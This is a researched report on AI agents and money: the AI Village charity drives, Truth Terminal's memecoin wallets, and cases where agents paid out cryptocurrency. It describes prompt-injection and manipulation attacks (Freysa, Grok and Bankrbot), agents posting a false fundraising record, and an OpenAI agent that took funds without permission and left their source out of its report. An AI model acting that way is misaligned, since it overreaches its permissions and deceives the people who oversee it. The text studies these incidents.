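On the tool's first day, 14 April, a bug lost all the requests the agents submitted, according to AI Digest, and the staff fixed it the next day. The agents later had to wait for answers. The tool works only if the agents choose to use it, because AI Digest tells them to ask but has not blocked their internet access. Willison had pointed out a similar weakness in December. Even if AI Digest took away the agents' email accounts, an agent with a browser could register for a new one.

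### The second drive

On 2 April 2026, the village's first anniversary, Binksmith set the agents the same goal again and recommended that they pick a widely known charity. They chose MSF. The village had more than a dozen agents by then, but he limited the drive to the most capable ones to make it resemble the first. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the work, and Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 joined near the end. The other agents played a role-playing game in another chat room.

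These agents could do far more than their predecessors. They built a 29-page website, made two videos and two games, and wrote a poem that would be unlocked when donations reached $500. A persistent supporter using the name Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't, and found broken links in its video descriptions. Because of this help, Tekofsky's claim that the closed chat revealed the agents' fully autonomous abilities is an exaggeration.

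Donations came in slowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $65 from two donors on the second day and $115 from three on the sixth. The total was $300 by 14 April and $510 from 17 donors when the drive ended ten days later.

The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* by Claude Opus 46 Model (2026), shows only $505 of its $5,000 goal, from 16 supporters. The agents' website combined donations from Every.org and DonorDrive, MSF's own fundraising system. A single $5 gift through DonorDrive would explain both differences exactly, so the correct total is probably $510.

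### A record that wasn't one

For the first twelve days, the agents tried to beat $232, a figure from one of Claude Sonnet's old pages that they mistook for the entire result of the 2025 drive. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro told the public that the campaign had reached $235 and passed the previous year's total by $3. The campaign had actually raised about 12% of what the 2025 drive did.

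Binksmith corrected the agents on 14 April, and they changed their target to more than $2,000. Their mistake misled readers about how the campaign was doing, though it did not put any donations at risk. Readers who wanted the new agents to beat the old ones would also have had less reason to donate if they believed this had already happened.

Other claims were misleading in smaller ways. The website had a thank-you letter generator, and Minuteandone objected that it felt like lying because the agents had not written the letters themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) told the Effective Altruism Forum that "EA-aligned analysis" supported donating to MSF, without saying whose analysis it meant. Opus 4.7 did correct its own errors in public, publishing three retractions in four days in a series of posts about verification.

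### Why did better agents raise less?

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | 2 to 24 April |
| Agents | Four at a time | At least four, more near the end |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Could viewers use the chat? | Yes | No |

The donor count for 2025 comes from the agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, and may double-count people who gave to both charities. Even so, the smaller number of donors explains less than half of the fall. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given as much on average as those of 2025, they would have raised about $1,300. A few large gifts may have raised the 2025 average, but the individual amounts are not known.

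The second drive's shorter length doesn't explain much of the difference in totals either, since it raised about $22 per calendar day, compared with $52 in the first. The village also ran for more hours a day in 2026, and Tekofsky says the project aimed for a similar number of hours in both years.

Her main explanation is that fewer people were following the agents. Viewers could no longer talk to them in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty now that many people used agents at work. Comments on the donation page support her explanation, as some donors seem to have given at least partly because they were fond of the agents. One called the agents precious, another congratulated them on their anniversary and included a poem, and a third wrote that anything that thinks was their brother. Someone who has spent an evening playing Wordle with an agent has more reason to be fond of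 it than someone who finds a link to its website.

The agents also directed most of their promotion at other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky traces this habit to the week before the drive, which the agents had spent talking to agents outside the village. The outreach restrictions must have encouraged it, since the agents needed permission to approach a person but could write to as many AIs as they liked.

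This effort helped a little. One donation came from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and the person it worked for, who had met the village's agents during that earlier week. Another donor had previously helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But an AI usually has no money to give, so the appeal must eventually reach a person.

It is harder to say how much the restrictions reduced donations. The approval tool probably made little difference, because the agents raised about $25 a day before it was introduced and $21 a day afterwards. The general rule against unsolicited contact applied throughout the campaign, so it may have lowered donations from start to finish. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet could send out a press release without asking anyone, but in 2026 a request for money would have been hard to justify under a test based on what the recipient gains.

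Websites that block bots made fundraising harder in both years. Reddit suspended o1 in 2025, and by the end of that drive the agents could not use either of their X accounts. In 2026 GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on X, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before. A lack of interest would explain the difference as well as any technical barrier.

The agents' own priorities also hurt the fundraising. Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents worried people would not trust a campaign run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment route instead of relying on the agents' good character. The advice was sound, but the agents put more work into proving that donations were safe than into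 finding donors.

The choice of charity may also have mattered, although Tekofsky doesn't mention it. In 2025 the agents picked two charities that GiveWell recommends and advertised them to effective altruists, who tend to take GiveWell's recommendations seriously. In 2026 they promoted MSF, a more famous charity, on the same forum. Readers downvoted Gemini's updates to below zero, and one reply warned the agents that their comments might be spam and that they hadn't explained how MSF related to effective altruism.

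## Who controlled Truth Terminal's money?

Andy Ayrey, who made Truth Terminal, held its wallets. The chatbot, known for obscene jokes, got $50,000 in bitcoin from a single investor in July 2024, whereas the AI Village agents raised $510 over three weeks in April 2026. By January 2025, people had also sent Truth Terminal cryptocurrency tokens with a listed value of about $43 million. It became famous as the first AI millionaire, though nobody could have sold all those tokens for anything near that much.

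### A religion invented by two chatbots

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In early 2024 he began having long, strange conversations with Claude Opus. To free up his evenings, he let two copies of the model talk to each other instead and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires' *Slop World* (2025) reports that they produced 9,000 conversations. In one of them, the models made up a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image that circulated online in the early 2000s. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion with help from another copy of Claude.

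He then fine-tuned Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, by training it further on a smaller set of texts. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and Ayrey's paper as the training material. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey put the amount at perhaps 500 megabytes, while the Argentine site MDZ gives 500 pages. Those two figures can't both be right, since 500 megabytes of plain text would fill more than 100,000 pages.

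The bot's character was partly an accident. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude forever. A mistake in his code gave too much weight to the moments when Claude had refused to go along with something he said. The bot behaved like a crude, attention-seeking teenager rather than a curious researcher, talking about goatse and saying it didn't want to be deleted.

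### Who chose the posts?

Truth Terminal first talked to people and other chatbots on a Discord server. Its first post on X appeared on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*.

A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey told CIP that he chooses among these continuations, picks out the important parts and has the model continue from there. He can therefore steer what the bot publishes without writing any of it. ChainCatcher's article about the grant, *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, reports that the model generated all the posts on X and that Ayrey reviewed them and released only some.

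In October 2024, when traders suspected a human author, Ayrey insisted that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he didn't put messages into its prompts. Both claims could be true even if he chose which tweets to post. In a note attached to a misleading post, X users stated that the bot writes the content and its creator curates and posts it (Birdwatch Archive, 2024).

Ayrey also said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. But he could stop a post before anyone saw it, so the number of deletions understates his influence. In 2025 he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". He has not said how much he held back. His practice may have changed over time, and MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial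 millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* (2026) describes software that let the bot read and post on X by itself.

### Fifty thousand dollars for an imaginary wallet

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers. On 8 July 2024 he posted "FREE @truth_terminal", and the two began negotiating in public. According to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case someone locked it up. Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin and asked where to send it.

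Truth Terminal had no wallet. According to Coinlive's *Truth Terminal*, the model had imagined an external brain with an internet connection, and later a bitcoin wallet. MDZ reports that the model gave Andreessen an invented address, much as Claudius later sent customers to a Venmo account that didn't exist. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. Without the correction, the transfer would probably have failed, rather than the money being lost forever as MDZ writes, because bitcoin addresses contain a checksum that lets wallet software reject nearly all invented ones.

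In mid-October 2024, when Andreessen wanted to distance himself from the memecoin, he called his gift an "unconditional research grant to @truth_terminal and its creator". A week later, in *Truth Terminal*, a page announcing their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) called the bot an autonomous chatbot and left Ayrey out of their description of the grant. The earlier description is more accurate because a chatbot can't own bitcoin and Ayrey had the key.

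MDZ reports that the bot first paid Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator, which it then used for its posts. The bot may have asked for this, but Ayrey was on both sides of the transaction. MDZ does not account for the other $49,000.

MDZ also writes that Ayrey connected the bot to the bitcoin wallet, but this is doubtful. In October 2024, Ayrey wrote of a strong pull towards giving the bot "the ability to transact on the blockchain", which implies that it could not yet do so (the post is quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*). He thought this ability was the least interesting part of the project. Other developers found it more interesting and built agents that could sign transfers themselves.

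### The token somebody else made

During the negotiation, the bot had suggested launching a token that only people who had engaged with it on X could buy. Its followers began replying to it as often as they could, hoping to qualify, but no token appeared and they gradually lost interest.

In October 2024 Truth Terminal began posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus". An anonymous user turned the name into GOAT, a memecoin on the Solana blockchain, using pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin. The token's creator tagged the bot, early buyers urged it to discuss the token, and it posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana". Squiffs reports that the token's market capitalisation started at $4,000 and soon reached $19 million.

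Ayrey said in a correction that someone other than Truth Terminal had made the token and "tagged ToT which then endorsed it." The popular version of the story began with a post on X by an account that warns about AI. The post claimed that Andreessen had sent money to help an AI agent "escape into the wild" and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers concluded that the bot had made the token, and DL News reports that the price doubled by the end of the day.

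Even after the correction, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), a scholarly paper on the risks of such agents, described an agent that received a wallet containing GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. The bot did promote the token, but Ayrey created the Solana wallet. MDZ reports that he created it after the launch because people wanted to send the bot some GOAT. The bot had no access to this wallet.

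### What the tokens were worth

Reports of Truth Terminal's wealth often mix up three sums. The first is GOAT's market capitalisation, which is the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence, whoever owns them. The second is the value of the tokens in the bot's own wallet at current prices. The third is the money that selling those tokens would raise, which might be far less, as with any memecoin.

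In mid-October 2024, GOAT's market capitalisation was just under $300 million and the bot's wallet held a little over $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. The bot therefore held less than 0.2% of the token that people credited it with creating. By about 21 October, its 1.93 million GOAT were worth more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki.

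People then began sending Truth Terminal other tokens. The most successful was Fartcoin, also inspired by the bot's posts, which reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. GOAT was soon no longer the largest holding (Blockworks, *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*). Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, describes a portfolio of more than 500 memecoins in January 2025, worth $43 million on paper.

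More than $25 million of that came from a little-known token called BORI, and another $7.4 million came from Fartcoin. Vasileva warns that selling the donated tokens would essentially have killed the projects behind them. If no one had bought the BORI, the $43 million would have shrunk to $18 million.

| Date | What was valued | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, at launch | All GOAT | $4,000 | Squiffs |
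| Mid-October 2024 | All GOAT | Just under $300 million | Blockworks |
| Mid-October 2024 | The bot's wallet | Over $500,000 | Blockworks |
| Late 2024, at GOAT's peak | All GOAT | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |
| Late 2024, at GOAT's peak | The bot's wallet | $66 million | MDZ |
| 23 January 2025 | All GOAT | About $320 million, calculated from the price | CoinGape |
| 23 January 2025 | The bot's wallet | $43 million | Vasileva |

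GOAT could have made up only a small part of the $66 million. Even at GOAT's peak price, the bot's 1.93 million tokens would have been worth about $2.5 million. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* likewise reports only $1.5 million in GOAT in a wallet worth about $40 million. It dates these holdings to April 2024, before GOAT existed, but the amounts match those of January 2025.

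### From Ayrey's wallet to a foundation

On 21 October 2024, Ayrey promised to transfer the bot's wallet to a trust or similar legal entity. He also promised not to change the wallet's holdings until there was a transparent process for deciding about them. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* quotes both promises.

Ayrey announced the legal entity, a foundation, three months later. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that it would manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property, and had enough money to hire staff, award grants and buy processors. Ayrey wanted the bot to become a "sovereign, independent entity" that year, according to *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025).

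It is doubtful that Ayrey kept the second promise. Two days before the announcement, he had sold much of the bot's Fartcoin. He and a finance committee had discussed the holdings in early January and accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, the sale was on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Selling privately avoided flooding the market. But Ayrey still described a sustainable council as future work, and the reports of the sale don't give the committee's members or the price. At the market price two days later, the 15 million tokens would have been worth nearly $22 million. A committee is better than one man deciding alone, but outsiders could not check its decision.

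Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT. Around the same time, a large holder swapped $1.2 million in Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and many traders suspected a connection to Truth Terminal. The amounts support that suspicion, because the purchase and the 1.93 million GOAT the bot held in October add up to 5 million, or about 0.5% of the supply, which is the share Vasileva reports.

Ayrey compared the foundation to a guardianship or conservatorship, in which one person manages the affairs of someone who can't. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports that he had gathered a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data. Ayrey chose the council himself, whereas a court normally appoints a guardian and can require the guardian to account for the money. Lawyers looked for a way to assign the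 tokens to the bot's legal entity without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill, which suggests that until then the authorities might have treated the tokens as his.

Ayrey has also called the wallet a "trust fund of a child star" and said that he discussed spending proposals with the bot, according to Index.vn. The bot's agreement does little to protect its money, because Ayrey controls the model's training. He also told Pirate Wires that the bot had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money, an offer that a real trustee would not accept from a child.

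MDZ reports that a non-profit foundation called Truth Collective was managing the assets in June 2026 because no legal framework lets an AI own them. Truth Terminal had not become the independent entity Ayrey had planned for 2025. The $66 million that MDZ says it earned was a peak value from 2024, and people can spend the money on its behalf, though MDZ writes that it can't spend a cent. By June 2026, the bot had about 250,000 followers, and programmers were still creating memecoins and sending it some, hoping for a mention.

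### How traders worked on the bot

The creator of a memecoin could send Truth Terminal some of the tokens at almost no cost, and if the bot then mentioned the coin, the tokens the creator had kept might become valuable. People who gave to the AI Village's charities had no such chance to profit.

Others put pressure on the bot directly. Pirate Wires describes an account that threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. The bot then posted about a token. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model offered promoted a cryptocurrency. He said he would have to rethink how the bot handled messages that mentioned it, and later built a filter that reduced its exposure to crypto.

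This is also evidence against the idea that Ayrey simply used the bot to advertise. He could easily have made it promote coins, but he tried to make it do so less. He evidently let through some posts about GOAT, but when every draft is an advertisement, someone who only selects among drafts has to publish an advertisement or nothing.

### How the bot moved the traders

On 20 October 2024, Truth Terminal misspelt "groups" as "grouops". Some traders thought only a person would make such a mistake, and GOAT fell nearly 60%, to a low of $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that the sell-off wiped out more than $150 million in market value.

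Ayrey replied that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X, because it began to imitate what it read. This is plausible, since language models continue text in the style of what comes before. But the traders were asking who wrote the posts, and who chose them mattered just as much, since Ayrey could have picked even a perfectly spelt post from many drafts.

The episode also put Ayrey in an awkward position, because part of GOAT's price depended on people believing that the bot was independent, and he was best placed to tell them how independent it was. He disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 at the time. He said that the tokens were gifts and that he had made no trades because using his inside knowledge would be unfair. He also said that he certainly hoped to benefit from the token.

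His announcement in January 2025 moved the market again. Within a day, GOAT had risen by 16% and Fartcoin had fallen by more than 16%, CoinGape reports. The foundation had already bought its GOAT and sold its Fartcoin, so it gained from the rise and avoided the fall. If Ayrey still held his 1.25 million GOAT tokens, they gained about $54,000 on paper. He also announced plans to donate them to the bot, and nothing suggests that he sold any at the higher price. But buyers outside the finance committee couldn't trade on equal terms with it.

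People who bought GOAT late took an ordinary speculative loss. Someone who put $1,000 into the token at its peak and held it until late January 2025 had about $250 left. Others made money by selling early, and the bot helped them find buyers by continuing to praise the token, often several times an hour. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Ayrey calling the episode "a study in memetic contagion".

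### The stolen account

In autumn 2024, someone took over Ayrey's personal account on X and used it to promote another token. Coinspeaker's *Hacker Exploits Truth Terminal Founder’s X Account, Steals $600K* reports that the thief gained $600,000 and that many investors suffered large losses. Some buyers tried to rescue the token, but its price recovered only briefly.

Ayrey said that the thief had "socially engineered" his mobile phone company. This suggests a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades the company to move a customer's number to another phone and then receives the codes that reset the customer's passwords. The thief did not have to trick the bot or get hold of its wallet. Suspicious activity continued on the account even after Ayrey first got it back.

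On 27 November, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player of using stolen accounts, including Ayrey's, to run memecoin scams worth $3.5 million. Qureshi, in *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug-Pulls*, explains that the organiser of such a scheme attracts buyers to a token and then withdraws the money that makes trading possible. ZachXBT claimed that the man had gambled the proceeds away. Ayrey later gave Pirate Wires a similar account of a hacker in Australia who lost the money in online casinos. The accusation against the player has not been proven, but there is good evidence that Ayrey's account was stolen.

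The thief exploited traders' habit of buying whatever seemed connected to Truth Terminal. By then, a post from the bot's maker was enough to get them to buy. Making the model harder to persuade would not have prevented this fraud.

### A millionaire or a mouthpiece?

According to Protos, the affair was a performance. Andreessen knew he was giving money to a person, and he and Ayrey jokingly played up the bot's independence for an audience that wanted to believe in it. Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. This account fairly describes who controlled the money. The bot could ask for $50,000 and endorse a token, but Ayrey created the wallets, and he and later the finance committee decided what to sell.

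It is less convincing as a description of where the bot's ideas came from. Nobody planned the goatse religion, which two copies of Claude made up while talking to each other, or the faulty training that gave the bot its character. Ayrey told CIP in an interview that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf by being so funny. He wasn't sure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in its posts, or the bot whose branches he selected. He also said that it spoke like a teenage boy but reasoned like a toddler, and that many people were making a lot of money from "a baby".

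People invested in a token because the bot had praised it, and some lost most of what they put in, even if the bot had no control over the money its posts attracted. None of them could demand compensation from the model. Protos argues that Ayrey was bound by the rules on truthful advertising and on promoting securities, however independently the bot wrote its posts. Disappointed buyers would most obviously pursue him, because he had built the bot, given it an audience and kept the power to stop it.

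## What happened when agents could send cryptocurrency themselves?

Andy Ayrey held Truth Terminal's wallets, so nobody could have emptied them by persuading the bot. Other developers let their agents send cryptocurrency directly. Three of these agents paid large sums to strangers: Freysa in November 2024, AIXBT in March 2025 and Lobstar Wilde in February 2026.

Of the three agents, only Freysa was clearly tricked. Someone probably broke into AIXBT's control panel, and Lobstar Wilde seems to have misread its own balance.

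### Freysa and the 482 messages

Freysa was a game in which anyone could pay to send a message to an agent. Its developers put up a prize in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and whoever got the agent to release the prize could keep it. The developers had told Freysa that it must never release the money and that this rule "cannot change under any circumstances", according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

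According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's public code, players could read these instructions in the public system prompt before they wrote, and the pool started at $3,000. The first message cost $10. Each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a maximum of $4,500, and 70% of every fee went into the pool. If 1,500 messages had failed, a countdown would have begun.

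Some players posed as security auditors, while others made emotional or philosophical appeals. Freysa rejected them all until the user p0pular.eth won $47,316.05. By then, 195 players had sent 482 messages, the last of which cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

The winner misled Freysa about what one of its own tools did, rather than arguing that it should break its rule. Freysa released the money, apparently believing it was doing something else. The rule could have stopped this only if Freysa had recognised that it was about to send the money. Refusing 481 of 482 messages would be a good record for an agent selling snacks, where each lapse costs a few dollars, but Freysa's one lapse cost the whole pool.

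Most of that pool had come from the players, as the developers had put in only $3,000. The players paid about $53,000 in total according to the fee formula, or about $63,000 if calculated from the final prize. Either way, they paid more as a group than the winner received. According to a reply sent to The Block in Freysa's name, 15% of the fees went back to players and another 15% went towards future games. The share for future games was at least $7,900, so the developers could lose this contest and still have more for the next one than they had put into this one.

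A player also won Freysa's second round, receiving $12,920.08 by a similar method after the developers had lowered the maximum fee to $20. In the third round, players had to get Freysa to say "I love you" within five messages, and the winner received $20,843.04.

In a later contest, described in *APort Vault* (2026), people attacked a payment agent at five levels of difficulty. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level, despite 853 recorded attempts. But the organisers had put a separate authorisation check between the agent and the money, so the unclaimed prize doesn't show that the agent itself was harder to persuade than earlier ones.

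### Who gave AIXBT its orders?

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent a stranger 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. CryptoRank cited the transaction record and reported that a scam account had tricked the bot. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) attributed the payment to two "malicious replies" but left open whether this was a scam or an exploit.

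The bot's maintainer, known as rxbt, said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". According to rxbt, an attacker got into the bot's control panel and queued two prompts telling it to transfer the money. Cryptonews' *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025) puts the break-in at 2 a.m. UTC.

In both versions, the bot obeyed two messages, but the versions differ on where the messages came from. A bot that pays because of a stranger's reply on X has been tricked, since such a reply should carry no authority. But a prompt in the control panel appears to come from the operator, whom an agent generally has to obey to be useful. If rxbt is right, the theft was more like the takeover of Ayrey's X account than like Freysa's defeat.

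The blockchain shows that the ether moved, but not why the bot sent it. A break-in is more likely than a stranger on X talking the bot into the payment. *Hacker breaks into AI crypto bot aixbt's dashboard to snatch 55 ETH* quotes rxbt as saying that the team had moved to new servers, replaced the keys and paused access to the dashboard. Those steps fit a break-in, and they would not stop someone on X from persuading the bot to send another payment. However, this explanation rests mainly on the word of the maintainer, who had a reason to defend the model because traders had to hold AIXBT's token to use its market analysis, and a gullible bot would have hurt the business. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* calls the break-in alleged.

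The ether came from what the bot called its "simulation wallet". The name suggests play money, but the attacker got real ether.

### Lobstar Wilde's enormous tip

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he recalls keeping the agent away from money for weeks before he got bored. He then gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and access to trading tools, and told it to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the assignment was instead to turn the $50,000 into $1 million without making mistakes.

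Strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, gave the agent about 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to someone who had begged for money on X, and mocked them in a post.

On 22 February 2026, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for him, then sent him every LOBSTAR token it had. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts the transfer at about 52.4 million tokens with a market value of $441,788, nearly 1,400 times what the user had requested.

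Pash traces the mistake to a crash earlier that day. The agent's conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it, so Pash had to start a new session. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but that step needs a working model. The files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but the agent had never recorded that it owned 5% of the LOBSTAR supply.

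The agent read its old messages to find out what it had been doing. It learned that it had a habit of tipping beggars, but not that it already held tokens. After buying more, it checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.

Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, also reports a rival explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the decimal places wrong. This is unlikely, because 52,439 tokens were worth about $440 at Whale Alert's valuation, not $320. That number is also the agent's whole holding divided by a thousand, so the intended gift would have had to match the leading digits of its balance by coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for why the agent sent everything.

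However, only Pash could easily inspect the agent's memory, and the blunder brought his project a lot of attention. Some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt. Pash gave a detailed account and admitted an oversight of his own, which makes his explanation fairly credible, but the public record confirms only the transfer.

Chloe counts the message about the uncle as social engineering. The story may have earned the sender a tip, but the agent gave such tips for its own amusement, and the story gave it no reason to send 52 million tokens. An honest request for $320 would have led to the same mistake.

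An agent can also make this kind of error with no stranger involved. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a system that carries out cryptocurrency transactions for its users. The system swapped 200 USDT, a token designed to stay worth a dollar, and received a false report that the swap had failed, so it made the swap again.

### Was it really $450,000?

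The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens got only about $40,000 from selling them. SolanaFloor reports that he sold them all within about fifteen minutes, but Whale Alert says he sold only some. If SolanaFloor is right, he got about 9% of their market value.

Pash puts the loss at $450,000, but the agent could hardly have sold the tokens for that much either. If it had sold them all at once, it would probably have received about as much as the stranger did. It had bought some of the tokens for only about $300 and received the rest as a gift.

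News of the mistake attracted traders, whose fees went to the agent, and Pash writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. SolanaFloor later valued the tokens the stranger had received at almost $550,000, again on paper.

### Grok's answer becomes Bankrbot's order

In May 2026 a theft exposed a different weakness, in how two agents worked together. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

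An attacker publicly asked Grok to decode a message. Grok's reply contained an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* uses Bankrbot's post and the transaction record to confirm the payment, and notes that the attacker didn't need a private key. The 3 billion tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

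The OECD's entry calls this prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a model will process. Even if that counts as persuasion, the attacker did not have to persuade Bankrbot, the agent that could move the money. Grok was only solving a puzzle, but Bankrbot took its answer as an order from the account that controlled the wallet. The mistake was to treat anything Grok posted as a decision by the wallet's owner. Teaching Bankrbot to distrust strangers would not have helped, because the order came from Grok.

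The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies because of this danger, but the developers had not carried the block over to the newest version. They restored it after the theft. A developer said that only whoever ran Grok's X account controlled the wallet, not Bankr or xAI staff. Since Grok writes its replies automatically, there may have been nobody looking after the money.

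The wallet needed a Bankr membership token to make such transfers, and the sources disagree about where the token came from. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) says that the attacker sent it, while The Insider says that the attacker found one already in the wallet. If the attacker sent it, a stranger could raise the wallet's spending authority just by sending it a token.

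An agent may also take money on its own initiative. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. When it couldn't get them for free, it used someone else's wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model briefly considered whether this was ethical, decided that the funds were effectively abandoned, and left their source out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this three months later.

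### Getting the money back

The newsroom could return Claudius's PlayStation, but nobody could reverse these transfers, whether the sender had been tricked, hacked or confused, so the outcome depended on what the recipient did next.

| Agent | Probable cause | Amount sent | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Persuasion | $47,316 | The winner was entitled to keep it |
| AIXBT | Break-in | 55.5 ether, about $106,000 | The team reported the thief's addresses to exchanges |
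| Lobstar Wilde | Memory error | About 52.4 million tokens, $442,000 on paper | The recipient sold at least some for about $40,000 |
| Grok and Bankrbot | One agent's reply taken as an order | 3 billion tokens, $150,000 to $200,000 | 80% came back, according to Bankr's developer |

Reporting a thief's address can help if the thief later tries to sell through an exchange willing to freeze the funds. Most of the money from Grok's wallet came back, but Bankr's developer said the holders of the stolen token would discuss whether the attacker could keep the remaining 20% as a reward for finding the flaw.

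Fixing a flaw after a theft protects only later transfers, which is why Chloe recommends extra signatures or delays for large payments. The operator can still reimburse the victims. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets and promised to reimburse all losses. The cause had not been established when Bankr made this promise. A security specialist suspected that someone had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankrbot, while one victim thought the thief had obtained the private keys. Some users said they had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and they depended on Bankr's willingness and ability to repay them.

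## Why could people talk agents into losing money?

Freysa, Claudius and Seymour Cash all gave away money or goods because of what people wrote to them. Anthropic's main explanation is that developers train models to be helpful. Other possible reasons are that an agent can't check who is writing to it, that long conversations push its task out of the context window, that Claudius's supervisor ran on the same model, and that many people tried to persuade the agents.

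Helpfulness and the number of attempts explain the most. The other three factors explain parts of particular cases. The evidence from the shops alone isn't enough to settle the question because too much changed at once, but several experiments since 2025 have compared models under the same conditions.

### Good at refusing, bad at bargaining

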